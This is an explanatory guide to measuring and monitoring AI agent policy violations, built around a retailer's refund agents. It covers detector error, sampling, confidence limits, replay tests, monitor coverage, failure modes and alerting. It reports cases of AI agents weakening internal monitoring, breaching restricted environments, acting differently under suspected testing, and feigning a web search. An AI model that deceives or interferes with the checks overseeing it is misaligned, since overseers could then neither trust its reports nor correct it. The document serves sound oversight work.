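The answer is right because the example supplied the exact specificity, which a real team has to estimate. If the team ran the detector on 20,000 sessions that it knew to be compliant and got 20 false alarms, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere between 99.85% and 99.94%. The formula gives 19 violating sessions at the upper end of that range and minus one at the lower end. When violations are this rare, a small error in the specificity can change the estimate by more than the actual number of violations.

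The retailer can avoid most of this trouble by having people review all 29 flags. If they confirm nine, specificity no longer matters, and dividing by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 9 / 0.9 = 10 violations. The estimate still depends on the sensitivity, and would be 15 if the sensitivity were 60%.

Teams sometimes compare uncorrected counts from the same detector across periods. This usually gets the direction right but understates the change. If the number of misleading sessions doubled from 10 to 20, flags would rise by only 31%, from 29 to 38, because the detector would still raise 20 false alarms. Dividing the nine extra flags by 0.899 recovers the ten extra sessions.

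The shortcut fails if the detector's accuracy changes between the periods. Williams and colleagues used fixed graders, which are models with set instructions for labelling each type of misbehaviour, and they present their rates as those graders' output. They warn that detecting deception often depends on the graded model's written reasoning revealing its intent. If a new model wrote down less of its reasoning, the measured rate of deception could fall even if it deceived people as often as the old one.

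### Reviewing sessions that nobody flagged

To estimate sensitivity, the team needs to know roughly how many violations the detector missed. The team can have people review a random sample of unflagged sessions and scale up the result. If reviewers find 2 violations in a sample of 1,000 from the day's 19,971 unflagged sessions, the estimate is about 40 missed violations that day (2 × 19.971).

OpenAI does something similar with its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Lightweight classifiers screen the activity, and a random 5% of what they pass gets further review. OpenAI takes this sample because it is still assessing whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

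With a 5% sample, each violation found counts as twenty in the estimate. If the second review found four, the estimate would be 80, with a 95% confidence interval from 22 to 205. But the second reviewer at OpenAI is also a model. The estimate leaves out violations that both the classifiers and the reviewer miss, so it is an estimate of how many the reviewer would have caught if it had read everything.

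Random samples are poor at finding rare violations. In the retailer's example, only one of the 19,971 unflagged sessions is a violation, and reviewers would have to read 95% of the sessions to have a 95% chance of finding it. Over 30 such days, there would be 30 missed violations among 599,130 unflagged sessions. Reviewers would need to sample about 57,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one violation, and around 320,000 to estimate the violation rate to within half of its true value.

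A small sample is still a useful test for serious blind spots. If the detector missed violations in 1% of the sessions it left unflagged, a random sample of 300 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one missed violation.

The team can also sample more heavily where violations are more likely, provided it weights the results. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged sessions involve a refund that a customer disputed, and 17,971 don't. Reviewers read 400 from the first group and find two violations, then read 200 from the second and find none. They read one in five sessions from the first group, so each violation found there counts as five, and the estimate is ten missed violations. If the team had pooled the 600 reviews and scaled up without weighting, it would have got 67. The estimate for the second group is uncertain because, even with no violations in 200 sessions, its violation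 rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 270 sessions.

Researchers use related methods to estimate rare behaviour in tests. Because direct sampling needs a prohibitive number of samples, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, break one very small probability into steps. Angell, Singhal and colleagues create unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful outputs more often, and use them to estimate how often the original would do so. A team can't use either method to work out how many violations it missed last month, because that also depends on what customers asked for.

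### When the count is zero or small

Suppose the retailer reviews a full day of 20,000 sessions and finds no case in which an agent revealed one customer's address to another. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of a clean day is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 sessions. In general, after zero events in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

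The limit depends on how many violations the detector catches and which sessions are counted in the denominator. If the detector catches 90% of violations, the limit rises to about 1.7 per 10,000. If an agent could have seen a second customer's address in only 1,000 of the sessions, the limit for those sessions is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. To claim fewer than one violation per million calls, the retailer would need three million calls without a violation, which takes twelve and a half days.

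Searching for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet requires more data. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds in about 700,000 sampled items from GPT-5.4's deployment. They assumed that their audit would notice any type that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. This let them rule out a new type only if it occurred in more than 2.86 of every 100,000 items. The rule of three would have given 0.43 per 100,000, but it assumes that the audit catches even a single occurrence. The evidence that the audit would notice ten occurrences is thin, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have found before release, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

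Counts above zero need a range as well. The table gives 95% intervals for the expected count, assuming independent events.

| Observed count | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

If the true rate were at the upper end of an interval, a count as low as the observed one or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, a count as high or higher would be equally rare. The upper limit for a count of zero is 3.7 here, not 3, because these intervals allow 2.5% on each side rather than 5% on one side. Twelve completed violations in 20,000 sessions therefore give a rate of 6.0 per 10,000 sessions, with an interval from 3.1 to 10.5.

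The comparison of versions 4.2 and 4.3 is also based on small counts. Version 4.3 made two-thirds of the refund requests, so if the versions were equally compliant, it should have made about 40 of the 60 forbidden attempts, but it made 36. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three, so one day of data can't show that version 4.3 follows the rule better. Ten days of data with the same proportions probably could, even allowing for clustering.

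Ratios between small counts are especially unstable. Williams and colleagues report a 17.9-fold increase in extremist content between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns. Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations in total, so the lower rate can represent only about one case. To avoid dividing by zero, they use Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half an event to every count and one to every total. For zero events in 20,000 sessions, this method gives a rate of 0.25 per 10,000, which is useful for calculating ratios but much lower than the upper limit of 1.5.

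### Control limits for daily totals

A daily total moves up and down even when nothing has changed. Control limits mark the range in which ordinary days should fall, usually three standard deviations on either side of the average. If the retailer averages 60 denied refunds a day and the Poisson model holds, the standard deviation is 7.7 and the limits are about 37 and 83.

Those limits are too narrow for most agent data. Allowing for repeated attempts within sessions raised the standard deviation to 10, which widens the limits to 30 and 90. Promotions, damaged deliveries and changes in the mix of customers add further variation. If the last 28 ordinary days average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, the variance is 225, almost four times the 60 expected under the Poisson model. Statisticians call this overdispersion. Limits based on the actual data are 15 and 105. The Poisson limits would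 raise a false alarm about one day in eight.

The team should leave known faults out of the baseline. If the 28 days included the day with the stuck session, the average would rise to 74 and the upper limit to about 305, so a day with 300 denied refunds would count as normal. Counting violating sessions instead of attempts greatly reduces this problem.

Limits also have to change with the amount of work. On a Sunday with 8,000 sessions, the retailer should expect 24 denied refunds, with Poisson limits of 9 and 39. Against the weekday limits of 37 and 83, the counts on most ordinary Sundays would look abnormally low.

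For rare violations, the lower limit falls below zero, so it can't flag a drop. A rule that averages two violations a day will have none on 14% of days. Three such days in a row have only a 0.25% chance, so the team can watch for runs of zeros or use weekly totals. A team that charts 50 rules separately should expect a false alarm on at least one of them about every eight days, even with correct limits.

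Published data from OpenAI suggest that rates can move considerably without a change of model. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates week by week and found that the typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between models. The categories that varied most showed the opposite pattern, with larger changes between models than within a deployment. An unknown part of the variation within deployments comes from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's model receives. A team that compares the last week of an old model with the first week of a new one could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

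### Springdrift's 37%

Few developers publish operating figures for a single agent. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports them for an agent that worked for one user and operated on 19 days of a 23-day period.

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | 3,797, of which 138 failed (3.6%) |
| Safety evaluations | 4,835 |
| Decisions to modify | 594 |
| Decisions to reject | 1,208 |
| Work cycles in the agent's log | 494, of which 383 were successes, 97 partial successes and 14 failures |

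The agent's safety system did not accept what it was checking in 1,802 of 4,835 evaluations, or 37%. The system evaluates incoming prompts and finished replies as well as tool calls, so some of these decisions may concern what other people sent to the agent, and the 37% can't be treated as the rate at which the agent tried to do something forbidden. Dividing the 1,802 decisions by the number of tool calls would give 47%, which is meaningless because many of the evaluations didn't concern a tool call.

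Brady attributes the high figure to active development. During the 23 days, he adjusted the thresholds and tried models from several providers. For part of that period, the system also ran its full evaluation on every reply, including replies to the user at the keyboard, which later received only simple rule checks.

One of his worked examples shows how the thresholds affect the counts. The system scores each action by how far it departs from what is acceptable. By default it modifies an action at 0.35 and rejects it at 0.55, but the part of the agent that sends email uses 0.30 and 0.50. An email containing internal web addresses scores 0.51, so the system rejects it. Under the default thresholds, the same email would have counted as a modification.

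Brady's explanation is reasonable, but the total can't confirm it because the total pools decisions made under different settings. A team in the same position should store the threshold with every decision and calculate a separate rate for each type of evaluation and each setting. It could also rescore the stored actions under the final settings to see how much of the 37% came from tuning. Even then, the result would describe only one agent with one user, as Brady stresses.

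### Comparing one model with another

A new model usually runs at a different time from the old one and does different work. Suppose the retailer's old model ran in September and its new one in January, when many people return gifts that someone else paid for, which makes it easier to refund the wrong person.

| | Old model, September | New model, January |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orders | 22 attempts in 11,000 requests (2.0 per 1,000) | 12 in 8,000 (1.5 per 1,000) |
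| Gifts | 38 in 1,000 (38 per 1,000) | 120 in 4,000 (30 per 1,000) |
| All refund requests | 60 in 12,000 (5.0 per 1,000) | 132 in 12,000 (11.0 per 1,000) |

The new model does better on both kinds of order, yet its overall rate is more than twice as high. To correct for the change in the mix of orders, the team can apply the new model's rates to September's mix. That gives 16.5 attempts on ordinary orders and 30 on gifts, or 3.9 per 1,000 overall, compared with the old model's 5.0. This method, called standardisation, works only for differences the team has recorded, and the retailer may not know which customers were in a hurry or which orders had confusing descriptions.

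In December 2026, OpenAI described the same difficulty in measuring its own models. Users, tasks and settings change between one model and the next. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors may miss them when they do. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done without them. A denied refund shows the retailer that the agent attempted it, but not whether the agent would have noticed the wrong name a moment later and cancelled. Results from OpenAI's internal use reflect how its researchers work, so they may not apply to other companies.

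OpenAI takes past production conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. An agent's next step may depend on a tool's response, so a separate model simulates that response, using a snapshot of the code the agent was working on and the tool calls and responses from the original session. The new agent can then act differently from the original without touching a live system.

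Williams and colleagues tested a version of this method on ChatGPT conversations. They regenerated only the next reply, graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the predicted rates for GPT-5.4 with the rates after its release. They also looked back at earlier releases and found 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between models. The regenerated replies correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult test prompts did so in 7.

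The exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model did about as well overall as the replays did. The largest error was for using the browser as a calculator. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

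This matters more for agents, whose work can involve hundreds of tool calls. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues asked a model which of two continuations was real and which was simulated. With a basic simulator, the model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, where guessing would give 50%, once the simulator had the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

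But that judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model may notice more. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in the method. An inconsistency in a simulated response can reveal that the environment is artificial, and the model may then behave differently. The direction of the resulting error isn't predictable. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being overseen respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, even though one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The company therefore plans to keep improving the simulation and checking its results against live deployment.

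The retailer could replay a few thousand stored refund sessions through each new version, with the payment tool disconnected, so that the old and new versions would face the same gifts and confusing descriptions. The simulator would have to generate a made-up result whenever the new version looked up an order that the old one had not, so the team should mark those sessions and calculate the rate with and without them. If the two rates differ widely, the replay can't show which version is safer, and the retailer would need to try the new version on a small, randomly chosen share of live sessions, with the gateway check still in place.

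## Uptime of the agents and coverage of the monitoring

All the rates so far are valid only if the gateway check was running and its records reached the log. The oversight team needs figures on the monitoring itself to tell an hour when the check was not running from an hour without violations.

### Availability of an agent

Availability is the share of requested service that a system delivers successfully. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, gives two ways to calculate it. One divides uptime by total time, and the other divides successful requests by all requests. Google prefers the second because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working.

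For the retailer, the two measures can differ noticeably. Suppose the fleet makes 400 tool calls a minute on a busy evening, 30 a minute before dawn, and about 7.2 million in a 30-day month. A 40-minute outage at either time gives a time-based availability of 99.91% for the month. Measured by calls, availability is 99.78% if the outage happens in the evening, when it loses 16,000 calls, and 99.98% if it happens before dawn, when it loses 1,200.

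The retailer also has to define success. When the check denies a forbidden refund, the system has worked as intended. If such denials counted as failures, measured availability would rise whenever the check broke. An agent that tells every customer to try again later has failed, even though the software records a normal reply each time. If customers can't reach the agents at all, the agents' log contains no failed requests, so the retailer should count requests on its website, before they reach the agents.

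### Four uptimes behind one figure

A single figure for "the agent system" combines at least four things that can fail separately. The agent answers customers. Its tools look up orders and send refunds. The policy check gives a verdict on each call before the gateway forwards it. The monitor collects the records and looks for violations that the check can't catch, such as misleading messages. A bad month might look like this:

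| Component | Uptime | Time down in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 99.95% | 22 minutes |
| Tools | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Policy check | 99.0% | 7.2 hours |
| Monitor | 97.0% | 21.6 hours |

The average of the four is 99.0%, but the agents could still have worked for about seven hours without a policy check. At the fleet's average of 167 calls a minute, that is 72,000 unchecked calls. The check correctly blocks 640 forbidden calls on an ordinary day, so about 192 would have gone through in that time.

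High agent uptime makes this worse. If the agents had been down for the same seven hours, customers would have waited for their refunds, but no agent could have sent money to the wrong person. When the agents are up and the check is down, the harm grows with every call. The usual dashboard also looks better than normal, because denials drop to zero, more refunds succeed and replies arrive slightly sooner. If the monitor is down too, no flags will appear afterwards.

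Google describes a similar choice for an application that stores contacts. Engineers keep the service running while they fix profile pictures that sometimes fail to load, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down if the application shows one user's private contacts to another. The retailer can apply this to its agents by measuring how long they ran without a working check and pausing refunds when that time passes a limit.

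### The error budget

An error budget is the amount of failure that an availability target permits. A 99.9% target allows 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days, or 43.2 minutes. The refund fleet makes about 7,200 tool calls in that time. The last column of the table applies if the agents keep working while the check is down.

| Target for the policy check | Permitted downtime | Unchecked tool calls | Forbidden calls that go through |
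|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 432 minutes | 72,000 | 192 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 7,200 | 19 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 720 | 2 |

Google uses these budgets to settle arguments between developers, who want to release new versions quickly, and the engineers who keep services reliable. Both sides agree on the target in advance and use the remaining budget to guide the decision. Google also weighs the cost of a stricter target against the benefit. In its example, a service with $1 million in revenue gains $900 by moving from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900.

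The retailer can do the same calculation for its check. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents about 17 forbidden calls a month, which would be worth $1,700 at an average loss of $100 each. The average is a poor guide if one of those calls might reveal a customer's address to a violent former partner, so the retailer may reasonably pay more than $1,700 a month.

Two of Google's other practices don't carry over to a policy check. Google once scheduled maintenance for its advertising website at quiet times and did not count it as unplanned downtime. A forbidden refund during planned maintenance costs as much as any other, so the retailer should count those minutes unless it also pauses the agents. Google also points out that users can't notice failures rarer than those of their own internet connection, which it puts between 0.01% and 1%. That is a sensible reason to tolerate a few lost replies,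 but not forbidden refunds, because a retailer that sends $260 to a stranger loses the money regardless of the connection's quality.

### When the check fails

When the policy check crashes or takes too long to answer, the gateway either forwards the call anyway (the check "fails open") or stops it (the check "fails closed").

| | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| The call | Runs without a verdict | Stops |
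| Cost of 43.2 minutes without the check | About 19 forbidden calls go through | Up to 7,200 calls stop, including about 360 refund requests |
| Counter that reveals it | Calls forwarded without a verdict | Calls stopped because the check was unavailable |
| Effect on the count of denials if that counter is missing | An unexplained drop | An unexplained jump |

The check can't update either counter while it is down, so the gateway has to keep both. Calls stopped by a fail-closed outage also need their own label, like the "unavailable" result that Anthropic's Cowork records. Otherwise up to 7,200 stopped calls would be counted with the usual 700 denials, and there would appear to be a surge in violations that day.

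If the gateway fails closed, the agents are available only when the check is. If the agents, the tools and the check are each down for 43.2 minutes at different times, customers lose 129.6 minutes and the service reaches only 99.7% availability. To keep the service at 99.9%, their combined downtime can't exceed 43.2 minutes, an average of 14.4 minutes each. During a long outage, somebody will be tempted to switch the gateway to fail open temporarily. The retailer should log that change as a separate event, with a name and an expiry time.

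The team can choose a different behaviour for each tool. Refunds can fail closed, since a customer can wait forty minutes for money, while lookups of delivery times can fail open. Lookups that return an address or a payment card should also fail closed. After any fail-open period, the team can run the missed checks on the stored traces. This replaces the estimate of 19 forbidden calls with a list of the actual ones, though it doesn't recover any money already paid out.

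A monitor that reads records after the event can't stop a call, so it fails open by default. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is working on a partial remedy that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, so that human review would in effect fail closed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes the company's own layers of protection, argues that having several safeguards reduces the dependence on any one of them. If the retailer added a second check with 99.9% uptime, and the two failed independently, both would be down at the same time for less than three seconds a month on average. Real failures are rarely independent, however. For example, two checks that read the same policy file will both stop if someone saves it with a typing error.

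### What share of the actions the monitoring examined

A check can run all month and still miss most of what the agents do, if their actions don't pass through it. Coverage is the share of agent actions that a given detector actually examined:

coverage = actions examined / actions taken

Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends this form, good events divided by total events, for service measures in general. The total is difficult to get here because a detector can report only the actions it received, so the count has to come from another source.

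Suppose the policy check examined 228,000 of the day's 240,000 tool calls, a coverage of 95%. If the other 12,000 were the refund requests, its coverage of the refund rules was zero. The retailer should therefore calculate coverage separately for each policy, as the percentage of opportunities to violate that policy that the check examined. The total number of opportunities is also the denominator of the violation rate.

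A detector misses every violation in the sessions it doesn't read, however sensitive it is. Suppose a model reads a random quarter of the day's sessions for misleading messages and catches 90% of the violations in them. It then finds 22.5% of all violations (0.25 × 0.9), so nine confirmed cases would suggest about 40 across the fleet. Correcting for sensitivity alone would give an estimate of ten.

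The team should state coverage with a deadline, such as "98% within ten minutes", because checks can lag behind the agents' activity. OpenAI checks some of its most sensitive workloads at the end of each turn and at certain points within it, and NDTV Profit reports that the company is moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes. The retailer's fleet makes 5,000 tool calls in half an hour, so a detector with a 30-minute delay might examine every call by the evening and still have thousands outstanding at any moment.

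OpenAI says it now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external deployments, and in all internal deployments that use tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* adds that the monitoring covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These statements describe which workloads the monitors are meant to cover, but don't give the share of actions that the monitors examined.

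Agents can run while some or all of their activity goes unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The test was a pilot and examined the system before OpenAI expanded it. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses, but METR and Redwood did not assess the later changes. Monitoring can also leave out whole workloads. In July, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face began in tests where OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not running.

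### guardscope's measurement

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) presents a way to measure the coverage of runtime controls, which are products that check an agent's actions as they happen. It lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, and eight arrangements of controls. The arrangements range from no control, through gateways and permission rules inside the agent's own software, to checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles files, programs and network connections.

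The measurement compares the control's record of its decisions with a kernel sensor's record of what the computer actually did. No product under test can select or change the sensor. In every run, a script makes the agent's software perform the same 15 actions, with no model involved that could vary them. Software then uses the two records to classify each action as checked, bypassed (it took effect without a check) or prevented (something other than the policy, such as a network filter, blocked it). Toyoda and colleagues treat the control's records as claims, and accept a denial only if the kernel's record confirms that the action never happened.

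Before each run, the script also requests an action that the policy must deny. The run starts only after the control has denied it and the record of the denial has arrived. Without this test, a control that had started but wasn't yet enforcing anything would appear to have poor coverage.

Two of the arrangements each checked 7 of the 15 actions:

| Arrangement | Actions checked | Actions bypassed |
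|---|---|---|
| Permission rules in the agent's software, plus a gateway | 7, all of them calls to tool servers | 8 |
| ActPlane, a control in the kernel | 7, none of them calls to tool servers | 8 |

The two sets of seven don't overlap, so together the arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though nobody ran them together. By contrast, adding a gateway to the permission rules gave more detail about some calls but covered no new routes. In the analysis on paper, five of the 15 routes escape every arrangement outside the kernel, even when a company combines them. The same analysis suggests that a kernel control could check 13 routes, but ActPlane did worse in practice because it checks only the event types its developers connected it to.

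Toyoda and colleagues got the same counts for a gateway with two different agent programs, which supports their view that coverage depends mainly on where the control is placed. They also classified the products already in use. Gateways, which check few routes, were the largest group, and only one product worked in the kernel.

These results don't mean that companies check 47% of what their agents do, because the 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, and each action counted once, however often a real agent would perform it. A refund agent that can act only through the retailer's gateway might have complete coverage, while a coding agent that can run any command might have much less than half. An action counts as checked even if the verdict was wrong. The kernel sensor records that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or session was responsible.

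The retailer could easily copy the test that must fail. Every ten minutes, it could send a $5,000 test refund without an approval, with the payment disabled, and confirm that the gateway denies it and that the denial reaches the log. The team has to label these tests and exclude them from the violation count, because they would otherwise add 144 denials a day.

### Finding out that data is missing

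A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at fixed intervals while it is working. If the monitor sends one every 30 seconds and an alert goes out after three are missed, the team learns of a failure within about 90 seconds, during which the agents make about 250 tool calls. A program may keep sending heartbeats after the part that examines records has frozen, so each heartbeat should include the number of records examined since the last one. Forty heartbeats in a row with "0 examined" on a weekday afternoon indicate a fault.

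Sequence numbers reveal individual lost records. Each gateway process numbers its records in order, so if the log holds 50,311, 50,312 and 50,315, two records are missing. A restart can reset the numbering, so each record also needs an identifier for the run that produced it. If the most recent records are lost, no gap appears until a later record arrives. The team can detect missing records sooner if the heartbeat includes the latest number issued. For example, if the heartbeat contains 50,320 and the log ends at 50,315, five records are late or lost. Neither sequence numbers nor a hash chain can reveal an action that never received a number.

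Late records cause a subtler error by making violations seem to fall. The delivery delay is the time between an event and the arrival of its record. If it usually stays below ten seconds and then rises to twenty minutes, the dashboard shows almost no violations for the most recent twenty minutes. The retailer can track the share of records that arrive within a minute, and grey out the part of each chart where records are still arriving.

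Many alerts can't detect missing data. An alert for more than 90 denied refunds a day won't go off if no data arrives, because no number exceeds the threshold. In Prometheus, a query on a series that has disappeared returns an empty result instead of a zero, so even an alert for "fewer than one" may not go off. The team needs a separate alert for missing data.

The rarer an event is, the longer its absence should last before triggering an alert. The check normally denies 700 calls a day, or about seven every fifteen minutes. If denials arrived independently and at a steady rate, fifteen minutes without any would occur by chance about once in 1,500 such periods, or roughly every fifteen days. Quiet nights would make false alarms more frequent. Monitoring the number of calls examined works better, since the fleet makes about 2,500 in fifteen minutes and the count falls to zero only when something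 is broken. For a rule that agents break only twice a day, flags are too rare for their absence to give a quick warning, so the team has to rely on heartbeats and test refunds.

### Twenty refunds without a record

All these signals come from the retailer's own systems and could share a fault. Reconciliation compares the log with an independent count of the same events. If the payment company's system shows 3,120 refunds from the retailer's account over six hours and the agent log shows 3,100, twenty refunds are unaccounted for.

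The gap is only 0.6%, but the retailer found only twelve completed violations that day. If agents made all twenty refunds and every refund broke a rule, the gap would contain more violations than the retailer counted all day.

The team should match individual payment references, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The same difference of 20 could consist of 25 refunds missing from the log and five that the log lists as successful but the payment company never made. If the team matches the references and finds exactly 20 missing, the explanations might be:

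| Explanation | Refunds |
|---|---|
| Staff issued them on the payment company's website | 11 |
| They fell just inside the six hours in one system and just outside in the other | 4 |
| A gateway process restarted and lost the records | 3 |
| Unknown | 2 |

The first two groups need only a better match. The retailer should add the three lost records to the log, with a note on where they came from, and check them against its rules. The two unknown refunds deserve the most attention, because an agent may have reached the payment company without passing through the gateway. When an action of a type that the control inspects has no matching decision record, guardscope always reports it as a finding, and the same rule suits the retailer.

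The payment ledger records only completed refunds. To check denied attempts, order lookups and messages, the retailer needs other outside counts, such as the order database's own access log and the email provider's total of messages sent. Some actions have no second record, and the team should list them as unreconciled.

### Measuring from outside the agent's control

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. An agent with enough access can therefore affect the statistics about its own monitoring, even during an unrelated task.

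The figures on the monitoring's status, like the log, should be kept on a machine that the agents can't reach. That machine should receive the heartbeats and send the test refunds, and the agents should have no credentials that let them send a heartbeat, change the check's settings or stop the monitor. Each time the check starts, the machine can compare the hash of the policy in use with that of the version the policy's owner approved. None of these figures should rely on an agent's own statement that the monitoring is on.

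With coverage measured this way, the team can interpret a day without violations. Suppose the dashboard shows zero misleading messages in 20,000 sessions, but the detector examined only 8,000. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate at which it would find violations is 3/8,000, or 3.75 per 10,000 sessions. If the retailer picked the 8,000 at random, that limit applies to the whole fleet. If the other 12,000 went unexamined because the monitor crashed at ten in the morning, the limit doesn't apply to them, because later customers and their problems may have been different. If the detector examined nothing, the team can't calculate a limit, and the dashboard should show "not measured" for that day instead of a zero.

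## Alerts, human review and reports

A detector achieves little if nobody acts on what it finds, even if it examines every action. A person has to work out what happened and decide what to do about it, and sometimes has to stop the agents before the facts are clear. People outside the company may also need to know about the incident.

### Six flags at 11:20

At 11:00 one Tuesday, the retailer's engineers install a new, faulty version of the gateway check. When an order lookup returns no card number, as happens with some gifts, the check treats any card as a match. At 11:02 an agent refunds $240 to a card that doesn't belong to the customer who paid. A second detector compares completed refunds with the original payments every twenty minutes, and at 11:20 it raises six flags.

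Software first groups the six flags into one case because they concern the same policy, tool and hour, so the engineer on call gets one message instead of six. A case should take the severity of its worst flag. Otherwise, if a stuck session has 400 denied refunds and one completed refund, the case could be labelled "blocked" and the engineer could miss the completed one. Grouping affects only the messages, and the log still holds all six flags.

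The message goes to this engineer because she can suspend refunds without asking a manager. She acknowledges it at 11:27, opens two of the six traces and finds that both involve a gift with no card number. At 11:41 she suspends refunds on gifts. She doesn't read the other four traces first, because more money could go to the wrong people while she does. The retailer gets about 1,000 gift refund requests a day, so if she is wrong, about 42 customers an hour wait longer for their money.

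The rest of the review can go more slowly. The payment ledger shows three more such refunds between 11:20 and 11:41, which makes nine. Eight went to the wrong person. In the ninth, the customer owned both cards. The disposition of each flag determines who has work to do next:

| Disposition | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The money went to someone else | Pay the right customer, try to recover the money, repair the check |
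| False alarm | The customer owned both cards | Correct the detector |
| Faulty policy | The rule blocks a refund to a dead customer's estate | The policy's owner rewrites it |
| Authorised test | The retailer's own $5,000 test refund | Leave it out of the violation count |

The suspension alone would stop new flags, so their absence doesn't show that the fault is gone. Before lifting the suspension, the engineer sends the repaired check a test refund for a gift with no card number and confirms that the check denies it.

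### A severity scale

People see the most severe cases first. A workable severity scale starts with a score for the harm and raises it for actions that the retailer can't reverse and for wide scope.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How much harm did the action do, or would it have done if nothing had blocked it? | 1 for a delay or a loss up to $200; 2 for a larger loss or a private detail revealed; 3 for danger to a person or a loss above $10,000 |
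| Did it take effect in a way that the retailer can't undo by itself? | Add 1 |
| Did it affect more than ten people, or does nobody know how many? | Add 1 |

One point is low, two is medium, three is high, and four or more is critical. Applied to some cases, the scale gives these results:

| Case | Harm | Can't undo | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $260 refund to the right customer on a lapsed approval | 1 | 0 | 0 | Low |
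| $350 refund without approval, blocked | 2 | 0 | 0 | Medium |
| Wrong delivery date emailed to 20,000 customers | 1 | 1 | 1 | High |
| Gift refunds to the wrong cards, number unknown | 2 | 1 | 1 | Critical |
| The same refunds, once the team has counted them | 2 | 1 | 0 | High |
| A customer's address revealed to a violent former partner | 3 | 1 | 0 | Critical |

An unknown scope counts as a wide one, so a case starts with a high severity that comes down as the team learns more. If an unknown scope counted as narrow, a team could keep severity low by not investigating. The dollar limits are arbitrary and another company would choose different ones, but it should set them before it has an embarrassing case to rate. The points only rank cases. A critical case isn't four times as bad as a low one, so an average severity is meaningless.

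The retailer's scale also gives too little weight to the agent's conduct. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception, rather than for damage. An agent that edits a log to hide a $5 refund would get only one or two points on the retailer's scale, yet after that edit the team can't trust its other figures either. The retailer should therefore rate any interference with logs, checks or monitors as critical, whatever the sum involved.

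### What deserves a page

A page is an alert that interrupts someone immediately, even at night. Paging makes sense only when a person can still prevent harm by acting within minutes.

| Route | Events |
|---|---|
| Immediate page | A completed action rated high or critical; a violation that is still going on; interference with a log or monitor; a check that has stopped while the agents keep working |
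| Queue for the same working day | Blocked attempts rated medium or higher; possible misleading messages; refunds missing from the agent log |
| Weekly trend | Blocked attempts rated low; refused approvals; repeated calls; cost per session |

Most blocked attempts don't belong in the first row because the safeguard has already worked. If each of the 640 on an ordinary day paged someone, the engineer on call would get a message every two and a quarter minutes and would soon silence them all. But a daily total of blocks outside its control limits should go to the queue, and the engineer should be paged when an agent tries one route after another around a block or when data stops arriving.

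Every page needs a second recipient in case the first is asleep. If nobody acknowledges the page within a set time, such as ten minutes, it should go to another engineer and then to a manager. Queued flags should go to whoever can resolve them. For example, a flag about an ambiguous rule should go to the policy's owner, and a flag about a missing record should go to the engineers who run the gateway.

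What the team displays depends on how soon somebody could act on it.

| Live view | Weekly summary |
|---|---|
| Open high and critical cases, with their age and owner | Violations per opportunity under each policy, with the range of uncertainty |
| Pages that nobody has acknowledged | Times to detect, acknowledge and contain |
| Whether the checks are running, and the share of recent actions they examined | Coverage for the week, with the length of each gap |
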